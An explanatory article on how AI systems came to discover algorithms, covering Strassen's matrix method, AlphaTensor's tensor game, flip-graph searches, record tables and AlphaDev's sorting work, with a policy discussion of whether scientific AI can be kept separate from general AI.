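# From AlphaTensor and AlphaDev to AlphaEvolve: how AI came to discover algorithms, and whether scientific AI can be kept apart from general AI

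## Algorithms, evaluators and the idea of separate scientific AI

Algorithm discovery is the use of automated search to find a new procedure for a computation, or a better version of a known one. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind applied machine learning to it with AlphaTensor (2022), which searched for ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaDev (2023), which searched for faster sorting routines. Each was a specialised system, built and trained for one family of problems and unable to do anything else. DeepMind's later systems FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) used large language models, the general-purpose technology behind chatbots, to generate candidate algorithms. In 2026 unreleased general models at the leading AI laboratories found major algorithms themselves.

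This history matters outside computer science because some people hope to get the scientific benefits of AI from systems that are good at science and little else. Whether that hope is realistic depends partly on how much the trained model, the search around it, and the automatic test that scored the candidates each contributed to these discoveries.

### What makes one algorithm better

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into a desired output. The long multiplication that children learn at school is one. Two algorithms can compute the same thing but differ greatly in efficiency, which can be measured in more than one way. A mathematician usually counts arithmetic operations. A programmer working on a tiny routine may count machine instructions, the elementary commands that a processor carries out. A company with a large computing bill cares about running time.

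A method with fewer operations often runs faster, but it can be slower on a real chip because the processor spends time fetching data as well as calculating. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) therefore ran searches with different goals in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced AlphaTensor. Some searches minimised the number of multiplications, and others minimised the measured running time on particular hardware.

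### Eight multiplications, then seven

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, one takes each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the entries in pairs and adds up the results. For two 2-by-2 matrices the four entries of the product C are:

- C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁
- C₁₂ = A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂
- C₂₁ = A₂₁B₁₁ + A₂₂B₂₁
- C₂₂ = A₂₁B₁₂ + A₂₂B₂₂

The schoolbook method takes eight multiplications and four additions to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices. For n-by-n matrices it takes n³ multiplications, since each of the n² entries of the product needs n of them.

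It looks as if nothing could be saved here. The German mathematician Volker Strassen apparently thought so too: according to Grochow and Moore (2017), in *Designing Strassen's Algorithm*, he was trying to prove that seven multiplications could not be enough when he found that they were. Strassen (1969), in *Gaussian Elimination is Not Optimal*, gave these seven products:

- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
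- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then produce the answer:

- C₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
- C₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
- C₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
- C₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆

The second line is the easiest to check. M₃ + M₅ expands to A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, which is the definition of C₁₂. The other three lines can be checked the same way, with more cancelling.

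Mathematicians have proved that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications, and that Strassen's solution is essentially the only one with seven (Jacob, 2025, *Strassen 2×2 Matrix Multiplication from a 3-dimensional Volume Form*).

### Blocks, and the exponent ω

When the entries are single numbers, saving one multiplication isn't worthwhile, because the formulas use 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. They become useful when the entries are themselves matrices. A large matrix can be divided into quarters, called blocks, and each block treated as a single entry. Swapping two matrices, unlike swapping two numbers, generally changes their product, but the formulas still hold because every product has the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right. One multiplication of large matrices becomes seven multiplications of matrices half as wide, each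 of those becomes seven smaller ones, and so on down to single numbers.

A matrix of width n = 2^k can be halved k times, so Strassen's method needs 7^k multiplications, while the schoolbook method needs 8^k. Since k is the base-2 logarithm of n, 7^k equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The extra additions do not change this growth rate, because adding two blocks takes only one operation per entry, and Strassen showed that the total number of additions stays below 6 · 7^k.

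For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, Strassen's formulas reduce the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. With additions included, the total falls only from 2.15 billion operations to 1.97 billion. Halving the matrices only until the blocks are 8 by 8, then multiplying those blocks by the schoolbook method, reduces the total to 1.10 billion, about half of what the schoolbook method needs on its own.

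Only some methods still save multiplications when applied recursively to blocks. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd published a method that replaces roughly half of the multiplications with additions and needs 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices. But it relies on reversing the order of factors, so it doesn't work on blocks and can't be used recursively. Comparisons of fast matrix multiplication methods therefore focus on those that work on blocks.

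The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω (omega), measures how far the recursion trick can go. It is roughly the smallest power of n that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) defines it exactly, as the greatest lower bound of the numbers a for which, for every ε above zero, some constant times n^(a+ε) operations suffice. The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and Strassen's shows that it is at most 2.807. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. By 1990 mathematicians had lowered the bound to 2.3755, but it barely moved for decades afterwards. Zadeh's bound, from October 2026, is 2.37115924. Also in 2026, OpenAI published a proof that puts the exponent at 9/4, or 2.25. The proof is formalised in Lean, a proof assistant,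 which is software that checks every step of a formally written proof.

Finding a better method for a small matrix is the more concrete way to lower the exponent. If a method multiplies n-by-n matrices with R multiplications and works on blocks, then recursion multiplies N-by-N matrices at a cost of about N^(log_n R). R is the scalar multiplication count, and a few values show what it is worth:

| Size | Multiplications | Resulting exponent |
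|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 (schoolbook) | 3 |
| 2 × 2 | 7 (Strassen) | 2.807 |
| 3 × 3 | 23 (best known) | 2.854 |
| 3 × 3 | 21 (needed to beat Strassen) | 2.771 |
| 4 × 4 | 49 (Strassen applied twice) | 2.807 |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 2.792 |

For more than 55 years, the best known method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices took 49 multiplications. Reducing that to 48 saves 2 percent on a single product, and the saving compounds with each level of recursion, reaching just under 10 percent for matrices of width 1,024 and about 19 percent at a width of one million.

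An algorithm may also work only for certain kinds of numbers. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas and Pernet (2025) trace the progress from an algorithm with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, to one with 48 for complex numbers, to their own, which also uses 48 but needs only fractions.

A record in the multiplication count is primarily a mathematical result. It does not guarantee faster software, so its practical value has to be measured separately. Jacob cites the judgement that methods with an exponent below Strassen's are "almost never implemented", and that those with a much lower exponent tend to have such large constant factors that they would be faster only on enormous matrices.

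### Scoring candidates without a human judge

Suppose a computer proposes a new list of products for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, A and B. Checking it is routine algebra. Each of the 16 entries of the answer is a combination of the 256 possible products of an entry of A with an entry of B, so a program expands the proposal and compares its 4,096 coefficients with those in the definition of matrix multiplication. If they all agree, the method is correct for every pair of 4-by-4 matrices. The score is the number of products in the list.

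An evaluator is a program that checks and scores candidates in this way, without human judgement. Finding a good candidate is much harder than evaluating one. The general search problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all its instances efficiently. Even for 3-by-3 matrices, nobody knows the minimum number of multiplications, only that it lies between 19 and 23. Automation is attractive because checking is so much easier than finding. A search can propose millions of bad candidates, for reasons nobody understands, and waste only computing time.

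Zadeh's bound on ω shows how imprecise a search can be when a good evaluator checks its result. His search adjusted 212,820 numbers at once in ordinary rounded computer arithmetic, and it optimized a simplified objective that can overstate how good a candidate is. He then converted the result into exact fractions and checked them with a separately written verifier. The proof requires only a valid candidate, so it holds even if the search missed a better one.

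Other evaluators are weaker. Running time fluctuates between measurements and depends on the chip. A program that passes a thousand tests may fail on the next input. If the evaluator has a gap, a strong search is likely to find it and return a candidate that scores well for the wrong reason. Much of science has no such evaluator, since no program can quickly certify that a drug is safe or that a theory is worth pursuing. Algorithm discovery is therefore a favourable case for automation, and success in it is limited evidence of what AI can do in laboratory biology.

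### Three ways to produce candidates

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The designers specify the situations it can meet, the actions it can take and a numerical reward. After the system acts and receives its reward, an update rule changes its internal numbers so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi this way, with no human games to copy. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which suggests promising moves and estimates how the game will end. Fawzi and colleagues could use the same approach because they found a way to express matrix multiplication as a single-player game. However, someone has to design such a game for every new kind of problem, and skill at one game does not carry over to anything else.

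A large language model (LLM) is also a neural network, but its developers train it on a huge body of text and code, at first to predict what comes next. It can write whole documents, including working programs, by making this prediction repeatedly. Further training makes the model better at following instructions and solving problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress to this further training and to letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. It also calls their abilities "jagged" because a model may succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. LLMs such as Gemini, Claude and GPT are general models that can do many unrelated tasks. Their advantage in algorithm discovery is that they can write a candidate algorithm directly as a program, without a specially designed game.

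Evolutionary search follows the outline of biological evolution. It starts with a population of candidates, scores each with the evaluator, makes altered copies of the better ones, scores those, and repeats, perhaps for many thousands of rounds. The altering has always been the difficult part, because random changes to a program's text usually produce a program that does not run. An LLM can instead read a high-scoring program and write a plausible variation on it, and from 2023 on researchers combined LLMs with evolutionary search in this way. The search loop is the fixed code that picks earlier candidates, prompts the model for new ones, has them scored and stores the results. It contains no trained knowledge, which makes it hard to tell at a glance how much of a discovery is due to the loop and how much to the model.

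### Speeding up one technology and not another

The policy question predates these systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to stop a technology altogether when it promises large profits and many independent states could build it, but that people may still influence how fast it comes and what comes before it. In biotechnology, for example, they could promote vaccines and antiviral drugs and delay biological weapons.

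It is less clear where AI belongs in such a scheme. Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, because he thought it could help with the other threats. Anders Sandberg, his colleague at Oxford, instead uses the idea to argue that methods for making powerful AI safe should arrive before powerful AI does. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg also describes "substitute technologies", which deliver the benefits of a risky technology with less of the risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels. A specialised scientific AI would be a substitute in this sense if it delivered the discoveries people want from general AI.

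In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues write that the strategy works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and someone can shift its timing. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps both conditions. Sandberg adds that the strategy works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. For AI, it also requires what one might call separation, meaning that developers can obtain the useful scientific capability without also building or releasing broad general capability. If the best way to find new algorithms is to build a better general model, money spent on finding algorithms also pays for general capability.

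Algorithm discovery makes scientific AI harder to keep separate from general AI, because better algorithms can make AI itself cheaper to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this by dividing AI capabilities into a narrow kind, useful for improving algorithms, and a broad kind, useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind enters the model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. A system that performs only narrow tasks could therefore still hasten the arrival of general AI. The paper acknowledges that this division is a strong simplification and that progress on narrow tasks may spill over into others.

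### What it would mean for general models to take over

*The new AI for science is different* argues that older scientific AI and systems such as AlphaEvolve are so different that a common name is misleading. The argument is persuasive as a point about design, but it leaves open whether the newer kind will replace the older. Absorption here means that replacement, in which general models take over work that specialised systems used to do. It can happen by degrees, and three questions distinguish those degrees.

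1. Does the system rest on a general model? A description of its parts is enough to answer this. A yes establishes dependence of some sort, but perhaps a weak one: if any old model will do, people could freeze a modest one, build good search loops around it, and go on making discoveries without advancing general AI.

2. Do its results improve when that model improves? Here a description is no help, and someone has to run the experiment: exchange the model, keep the search loop, the evaluator and the computing budget the same, and compare. If stronger models give clearly better algorithms, scientists have a standing reason to want stronger general models. If the results hardly change, the credit belongs mostly to the loop and the evaluator.

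3. Can a general model do the work without purpose-built machinery? The test is to hand it the problem with nothing beyond the tools it has for any other task. Success would make separation hardest to maintain, since anyone who released the general model would release the scientific capability with it. Specialised systems might survive even so, wherever they are cheaper or more reliable.

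## AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game (2022)

AlphaTensor takes in a block of numbers and outputs three short lists of numbers, which together describe one simple block. Mathematicians had long known how to write any method for multiplying matrices of a fixed size as a sum of such simple blocks, so AlphaTensor's outputs can be combined into new algorithms.

### A matrix product as a block of numbers

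Each entry of a matrix product C = AB is a sum of products of one entry of A with one entry of B. A record of which pairs belong in which entry of C therefore describes the whole operation. For 2-by-2 matrices, this record fits into a 4 × 4 × 4 block of cells, with the four entries of A along one edge, the four entries of B along another, and the four entries of C along the third. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is part of the sum for its C entry, and 0 otherwise. For example, C₁₂ = A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, so the layer for C₁₂ has a 1 in the cells (A₁₁, B₁₂) and (A₁₂, B₂₂) and a 0 in the other fourteen. The whole block has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

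Mathematicians call such a block a tensor. The tensor for n-by-n matrices has n² cells along each edge and contains n³ ones. It does not depend on the numbers in A and B, so any result about it holds for all matrices of that size.

A single multiplication also corresponds to a block, but a simpler one. It takes three lists, u, v and w, with one number for each entry of A, B and C respectively. The lists u and v give the combinations of entries to multiply, and w gives how much of the result goes into each entry of C. The cell in position (i, j, k) then holds uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, two of Strassen's seven products look like this:

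- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂), which he added to C₁₂ and C₂₂, has u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1).
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂, which he added to C₁₂ and subtracted from C₁₁, has u = (1, 1, 0, 0), v = (0, 0, 0, 1) and w = (−1, 1, 0, 0).

Each of the two blocks has four cells that are not zero. Adding the blocks cell by cell gives:

| Cell | M₃ | M₅ | Sum | Matrix multiplication tensor |
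|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁₁, B₁₂, C₁₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A₁₂, B₂₂, C₁₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A₁₁, B₂₂, C₁₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A₁₁, B₁₂, C₂₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A₁₁, B₂₂, C₂₂ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A₁₁, B₂₂, C₁₁ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A₁₂, B₂₂, C₁₁ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The layer for C₁₂ is now correct, but four cells in other layers are wrong. Strassen's other five products correct those cells and supply the six 1s still missing.

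If R simple blocks add up to the tensor, the R multiplications behind them give every entry of C exactly the right pairs, so they form an algorithm for computing C. Conversely, any algorithm that assembles C from R products, each multiplying a combination of A entries by a combination of B entries, gives R simple blocks that add up to the tensor. Finding an algorithm with fewer multiplications therefore means finding a shorter sum. The smallest possible R is the rank of the tensor.

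### The rules of TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for a short sum into a game for one player, which they called TensorGame:

1. The game starts with the tensor for the chosen matrix size.
2. On each move the player chooses three lists u, v and w, with entries from a small fixed set such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The game subtracts the corresponding simple block from the tensor.
3. Each move costs one point.
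4. The game ends when every cell holds 0, or when the player reaches a limit on the number of moves. A player who hits the limit loses extra points, according to an upper estimate of how many more moves the remaining block would take.

When every cell holds 0, the subtracted blocks must add up to the original tensor. Every completed game is therefore a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move. The schoolbook method for 2-by-2 matrices takes eight moves and scores −8, while Strassen's method scores −7.

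Progress is hard to judge during the game. A schoolbook move clears one cell and changes no others, so it looks like progress. If a player opens with Strassen's M₃ instead, one cell clears and three empty ones fill up, which raises the number of non-zero cells from eight to ten. Opening with M₁ raises it to twelve. Each of Strassen's seven moves increases the number of non-zero cells when it comes first, and the saving appears only at the end, so a player who judged moves by how many cells they cleared would never find his algorithm.

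### How AlphaTensor plays

Board games have the same difficulty, since a good move can look bad for a long time. AlphaTensor is adapted from AlphaZero and, like it, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network receives the current block and the last few moves. It returns promising next moves and an estimate of the final score.

The main obstacle is the number of possible moves. A Go player chooses among a few hundred. For 4-by-4 matrices, u, v and w have 16 entries each, and with five allowed values per entry there are 5⁴⁸ moves, or about 3.6 × 10³³. DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), gives the same order of magnitude for one setting, and the research paper puts most of the interesting cases above 10¹². No program can list that many moves and give each a probability. AlphaTensor's network instead generates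 a move piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model generates a sentence. It produces a handful of candidates this way, and the search considers only those.

The tree search then simulates the candidate moves before making one. In each simulation, it follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a block it has not examined yet. The network supplies candidate moves and a score estimate for that block, and the search uses the estimate to update every move that led there. The search favours moves that have good estimates and high network probability and that it has not yet tried often. After many simulations, it makes a real move, usually one it visited often, and starts again from the new position. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer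 to the actual score. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn produces better training examples.

AlphaZero's search values a position by its average expected result, which makes sense against an opponent. Fawzi and colleagues made AlphaTensor use an optimistic estimate instead, because TensorGame has no opponent and no element of chance, and one excellent game is worth more than many decent ones.

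According to the paper, a plain AlphaZero agent would have done much worse. The researchers added several things that came from their knowledge of the problem:

- Synthetic examples. Splitting a tensor into simple blocks is hard, but going the other way is easy: one picks random blocks and adds them up. The researchers made 5 million such tensors, each with a known solution, and trained the network to reproduce the solutions while it was also learning from its own games. The mixture worked much better than either kind of training alone, even though random tensors do not resemble the one for matrix multiplication.
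- Changes of basis. One can rewrite the tensor in different coordinates without changing its rank, and convert a solution back afterwards. AlphaTensor typically played in about 100,000 randomly chosen coordinate systems in parallel. It only needed to succeed in one of them.
- Symmetry. The order of the moves makes no difference to the sum, so the researchers created extra training examples by swapping moves in finished games. They also shuffled coordinates and flipped signs at random, and designed the network to disregard the order of the rows and columns in its input.

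DeepMind trained one agent on all matrix sizes up to 5 by 5, including rectangular ones, and found that practice on one size helped with others. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), while 1,600 other processes played the games.

### What people supplied and what the system could not do

AlphaTensor started without any known fast algorithm. It rediscovered Strassen's method and the 23-multiplication method for 3-by-3 matrices that Julian Laderman published in 1976. But people supplied the tensor encoding, the rules, the score, the allowed entries and most of the tricks that made learning feasible, while AlphaTensor learned to choose which blocks to subtract next.

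Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed set of entries is a limitation, because a good algorithm may need a number outside it. In ordinary arithmetic they used whole numbers, and chose coordinate changes that kept the results whole. The 2025 methods for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications use complex numbers or fractions, so this version of the game could not have produced them.

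The game extends to other operations whose outputs are sums of products, where each product multiplies one number from each of two inputs. One example is multiplying a list of n numbers by a skew-symmetric matrix, whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal. AlphaTensor found good solutions for n from 3 to 6. The researchers noticed a pattern in these solutions, extended it to every n and proved that it works. The resulting method needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods for large n.

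AlphaTensor works only on this family of operations. It cannot sort a list, because sorting depends on comparing numbers and has no such tensor. It also cannot write a program or explain a result.

### Results in multiplications and in seconds

The best-known result is a method for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. It works only modulo 2, the arithmetic of 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0. When the method is applied recursively to n-by-n matrices, the number of operations grows as n^2.778. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did not get below 49 multiplications, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different methods that use 49. People had previously known only Strassen's.

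AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply some rectangular matrices in ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one takes 100 multiplications with the schoolbook method. People had reduced this to 80, and AlphaTensor reduced it to 76. By combining AlphaTensor's methods for small matrices, the researchers also improved on the best known methods for more than 70 larger products, with dimensions up to 12.

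In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the score to include speed. Once AlphaTensor had completed a correct algorithm, the program ran it on a real chip and subtracted points for the time it took. They tested matrices of width 8,192, each divided into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks of width 2,048, on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU) and a second-generation TPU. The chips multiplied the blocks using their standard routine. According to the announcement, the new algorithms were 10 to 20 percent faster than commonly used ones on the same hardware. The paper reports medians over 200 runs, with variation between runs below 0.4 percentage points.

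These speed-ups arose because the compiler, the software that translates the program into instructions for the chip, could merge the algorithms' steps more efficiently. The algorithms have the same theoretical complexity as Strassen's method applied twice, so they save no multiplications relative to it, and they use more additions. The 10 to 20 percent gain is measured against standard multiplication, so Strassen's method could probably provide part of it, although AlphaTensor's algorithms were faster than that method in the tests. An algorithm tuned for the GPU did less well on the TPU, and vice versa. The experiment is good evidence that a search can optimise for a particular machine without built-in knowledge of it, but weaker evidence of a general advance in fast multiplication.

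### The reply from conventional search

AlphaTensor had just lowered the record for multiplying 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, two mathematicians in Linz, Austria, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), lowered it to 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}*, a note whose title includes the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. They also presented a 47-multiplication method for 4-by-4 matrices that differed from AlphaTensor's, which they had found by starting from the schoolbook method.

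Their technique involves no learning at all. They describe it in full in a second paper, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*. It starts with a correct algorithm and makes small random changes that keep it correct. The basic change, a flip, applies to any two products that have a factor in common. Two products from the schoolbook method for 2-by-2 matrices can serve as an example:

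- Before the flip: A₁₁ × B₁₁, added to C₁₁, and A₁₁ × B₁₂, added to C₁₂.
- After the flip: A₁₁ × (B₁₁ + B₁₂), added to C₁₁, and A₁₁ × B₁₂, added to C₁₂ and subtracted from C₁₁.

The new first product adds an extra A₁₁B₁₂ to C₁₁, but the subtraction removes it. The algorithm still uses the same number of multiplications and gives the right answer. In tensor terms, two blocks with the same u exchange parts of their v and w. A flip can also start from a shared v or w.

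A single flip does not shorten the algorithm, but after many flips, two products may agree in two of their three lists. If both multiply the same combination of A entries by the same combination of B entries, for instance, the algorithm can compute that product once, which saves one multiplication. Kauers and Moosbauer call this a reduction. The flip graph is the network of all correct algorithms for a given size, linked by flips and reductions, and the search is a random walk through it.

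For 2-by-2 matrices modulo 2, the part of the graph around the schoolbook method is small enough to map completely. It has 272 points and 1,183 links if algorithms that differ only by a symmetry count as the same. Only 7 of the links are reductions, and the shortest path to Strassen's algorithm has eight steps. The graph for 3-by-3 matrices is far too large to map, but more than 95 percent of random walks of up to 10 million steps got from 27 multiplications down to Laderman's 23. None reached 22. An ordinary computer can take 100 million steps in minutes with almost no memory. For larger matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer kept a pool of 20,000 algorithms for each number of multiplications and started new walks from random members of it.

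They searched modulo 2 because products share factors more often when there are only two numbers to choose from. Afterwards they tried to convert each result to ordinary arithmetic by extending it from modulo 2 to modulo 4, then to modulo 8, and so on, a procedure known as Hensel lifting. It failed at the first step for all of their more than 100,000 methods with 47 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices, which confirms that AlphaTensor's most famous result belongs to a special arithmetic. It succeeded for other sizes. By December 2022 the comparison stood as follows:

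| Product | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 |

The random walk matched or beat AlphaTensor at every size up to 5 by 5, but its best result for 5-by-5 matrices modulo 2 built on AlphaTensor's. Starting from the schoolbook method, Kauers and Moosbauer got only as far as 97 multiplications. When they started from AlphaTensor's 96 instead, they reached 95 within seconds. AlphaTensor's records also came first and prompted the reply.

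Even so, a simpler search could probably have done most of what the trained network did. AlphaTensor and flip graphs both depend on the tensor encoding and an exact test of correctness, and these seem to have mattered more than the learning. Flip graphs may even have a structural advantage, because a walk can stop at any point with a correct algorithm, while an unfinished game of TensorGame yields none.

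### Who holds the records at the end of 2026

Later researchers improved the random walk. In 2024 Yamato Arai and colleagues added the "plus" move, which makes an algorithm one multiplication longer so that a stuck walk can continue. In *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025), Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta make a plus move after 50,000 steps without progress and give up a walk after a million. They report that without plus moves and a varied pool, walks would often end at unnecessarily long algorithms. Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the walk to symmetric algorithms, which shrinks the search space, and reached 93 multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices and 153 for 6-by-6. In *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, Kauers and Wood note that these two algorithms do not depend on a special arithmetic.

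Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2*, rebuilt the search for graphics processors and reached more than a billion steps per second. Starting from the schoolbook method, their program found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. This took about 40 seconds on average on a single Nvidia H200, and the program succeeded in all ten runs. AlphaTensor trained for a week. The two times aren't directly comparable, because AlphaTensor covered many matrix sizes at once and ran on older chips, but the gap is still very large. Medley and colleagues also lowered the record for 7-by-7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245.

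AlphaTensor still appears in the record lists. Alexandre Sedoglavic, who maintains the standard online catalogue of these methods, credits it in *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* with the 76-multiplication method for 4-by-5 times 5-by-5 matrices. For 4-by-4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, the record is 48 multiplications, from AlphaEvolve and the work that followed it. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2.

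| Product | Arithmetic | Fewest known multiplications | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 by 2×2 | any | 7 (proved minimal) | Strassen, by hand |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | any | 23 | Laderman, by hand |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 47 | AlphaTensor |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | with division by 2 | 48 | AlphaEvolve for complex numbers, later work for fractions |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 76 | AlphaTensor |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | any | 93 | Moosbauer and Poole, flip graphs |
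| 6×6 by 6×6 | any | 153 | Moosbauer and Poole, flip graphs |
| 7×7 by 7×7 | modulo 2 | 245 | Medley and colleagues, flip graphs |

The 3-by-3 entry has held since 1976, and a recent proof partly explains why. In October 2026 Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, proved that every method modulo 2 needs at least 23 multiplications. A method with whole-number coefficients still works when each coefficient is replaced by its remainder after division by 2, so 23 is the minimum for whole numbers too. AlphaTensor searched for methods with whole-number coefficients or modulo 2, so it could not have beaten Laderman. The question remains open for other coefficients. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*, cites a new proof by Andrey Ivanov that raises the lower bound from 19 to 21 for all kinds of coefficients. A method with 21 or 22 multiplications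 would need halves, or other coefficients with no counterpart modulo 2.

Other methods besides flip graphs are also competitive without a language model or a game-playing agent. Perminov collected 62,029 essentially different 23-multiplication methods for 3-by-3 matrices. More than half came from numerical optimisation, which gradually adjusts the coefficients until the error vanishes and then converts them to exact values. For larger matrices, most progress comes from combining methods for smaller ones. In *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, Perminov (2026) examined 680 matrix formats with dimensions up to 16 and improved on the best multiplication counts in his earlier survey for 207 of them. Only about a tenth of these improvements came directly from the flip-graph search. He ran the experiments on a laptop and a desktop computer.

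## AlphaDev: shorter sorting routines in machine instructions (2023)

DeepMind presented AlphaDev eight months after AlphaTensor. AlphaDev writes a program directly, one processor instruction at a time, so it can work on problems such as sorting that are not represented by a tensor. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it mainly to look for faster ways to sort three, four or five numbers.

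Short lists matter because programs that sort long lists break them into short ones. Quicksort, for example, picks one item, moves smaller items to one side and larger ones to the other, then sorts each side the same way. Once a piece has only a few items, a standard library often switches to a routine written for exactly that number. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers call these routines trillions of times a day.

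### Sorting with a handful of instructions

Compilers translate languages such as C++ into assembly instructions, a readable form of a processor's machine instructions. The processor does its work in registers, a small number of very fast storage slots, and exchanges data with the much larger main memory. AlphaDev used a small part of the instruction set of x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers:

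- A mov copies a value from one place to another.
- A cmp compares two values and records the outcome.
- A conditional move, such as cmovl or cmovg, copies a value only if the last comparison came out in a certain way, here "less" or "greater".
- A jump continues the program at a different point, for instance if the last comparison came out "less".

Conditional jumps, or branches, can be slow. A processor starts on the next instructions before it knows the result of a comparison, so it has to guess which way the program will go, and a wrong guess wastes that work. For short lists, programmers can avoid branches with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. This was established practice before AlphaDev, and Mankowitz and colleagues cite *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2019), among other works,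 for the speed of such networks.

On x86, each compare-and-swap step takes four instructions: a mov that saves a copy of one value, a cmp and two conditional moves. Sorting three items takes three steps, or 12 instructions. Loading the items takes three more and storing them another three, for a total of 18, which was the human benchmark for AlphaDev to beat.

### The assembly game

AlphaDev plays AssemblyGame, a single-player game that starts with an empty program. Each move appends one instruction. AlphaDev sees the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. The reward depends on how much of the output is correct and on either the program's length or its measured running time. The game ends after a limited number of moves.

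For three items there are only 13 test inputs, one for each possible ordering, including ties. Four items have 75 orderings and five have 541. A fixed-length sort that passes every test for its length is correct for all lists of that length, because the program contains no constants and can only copy and compare the items, so its behavior depends only on their order.

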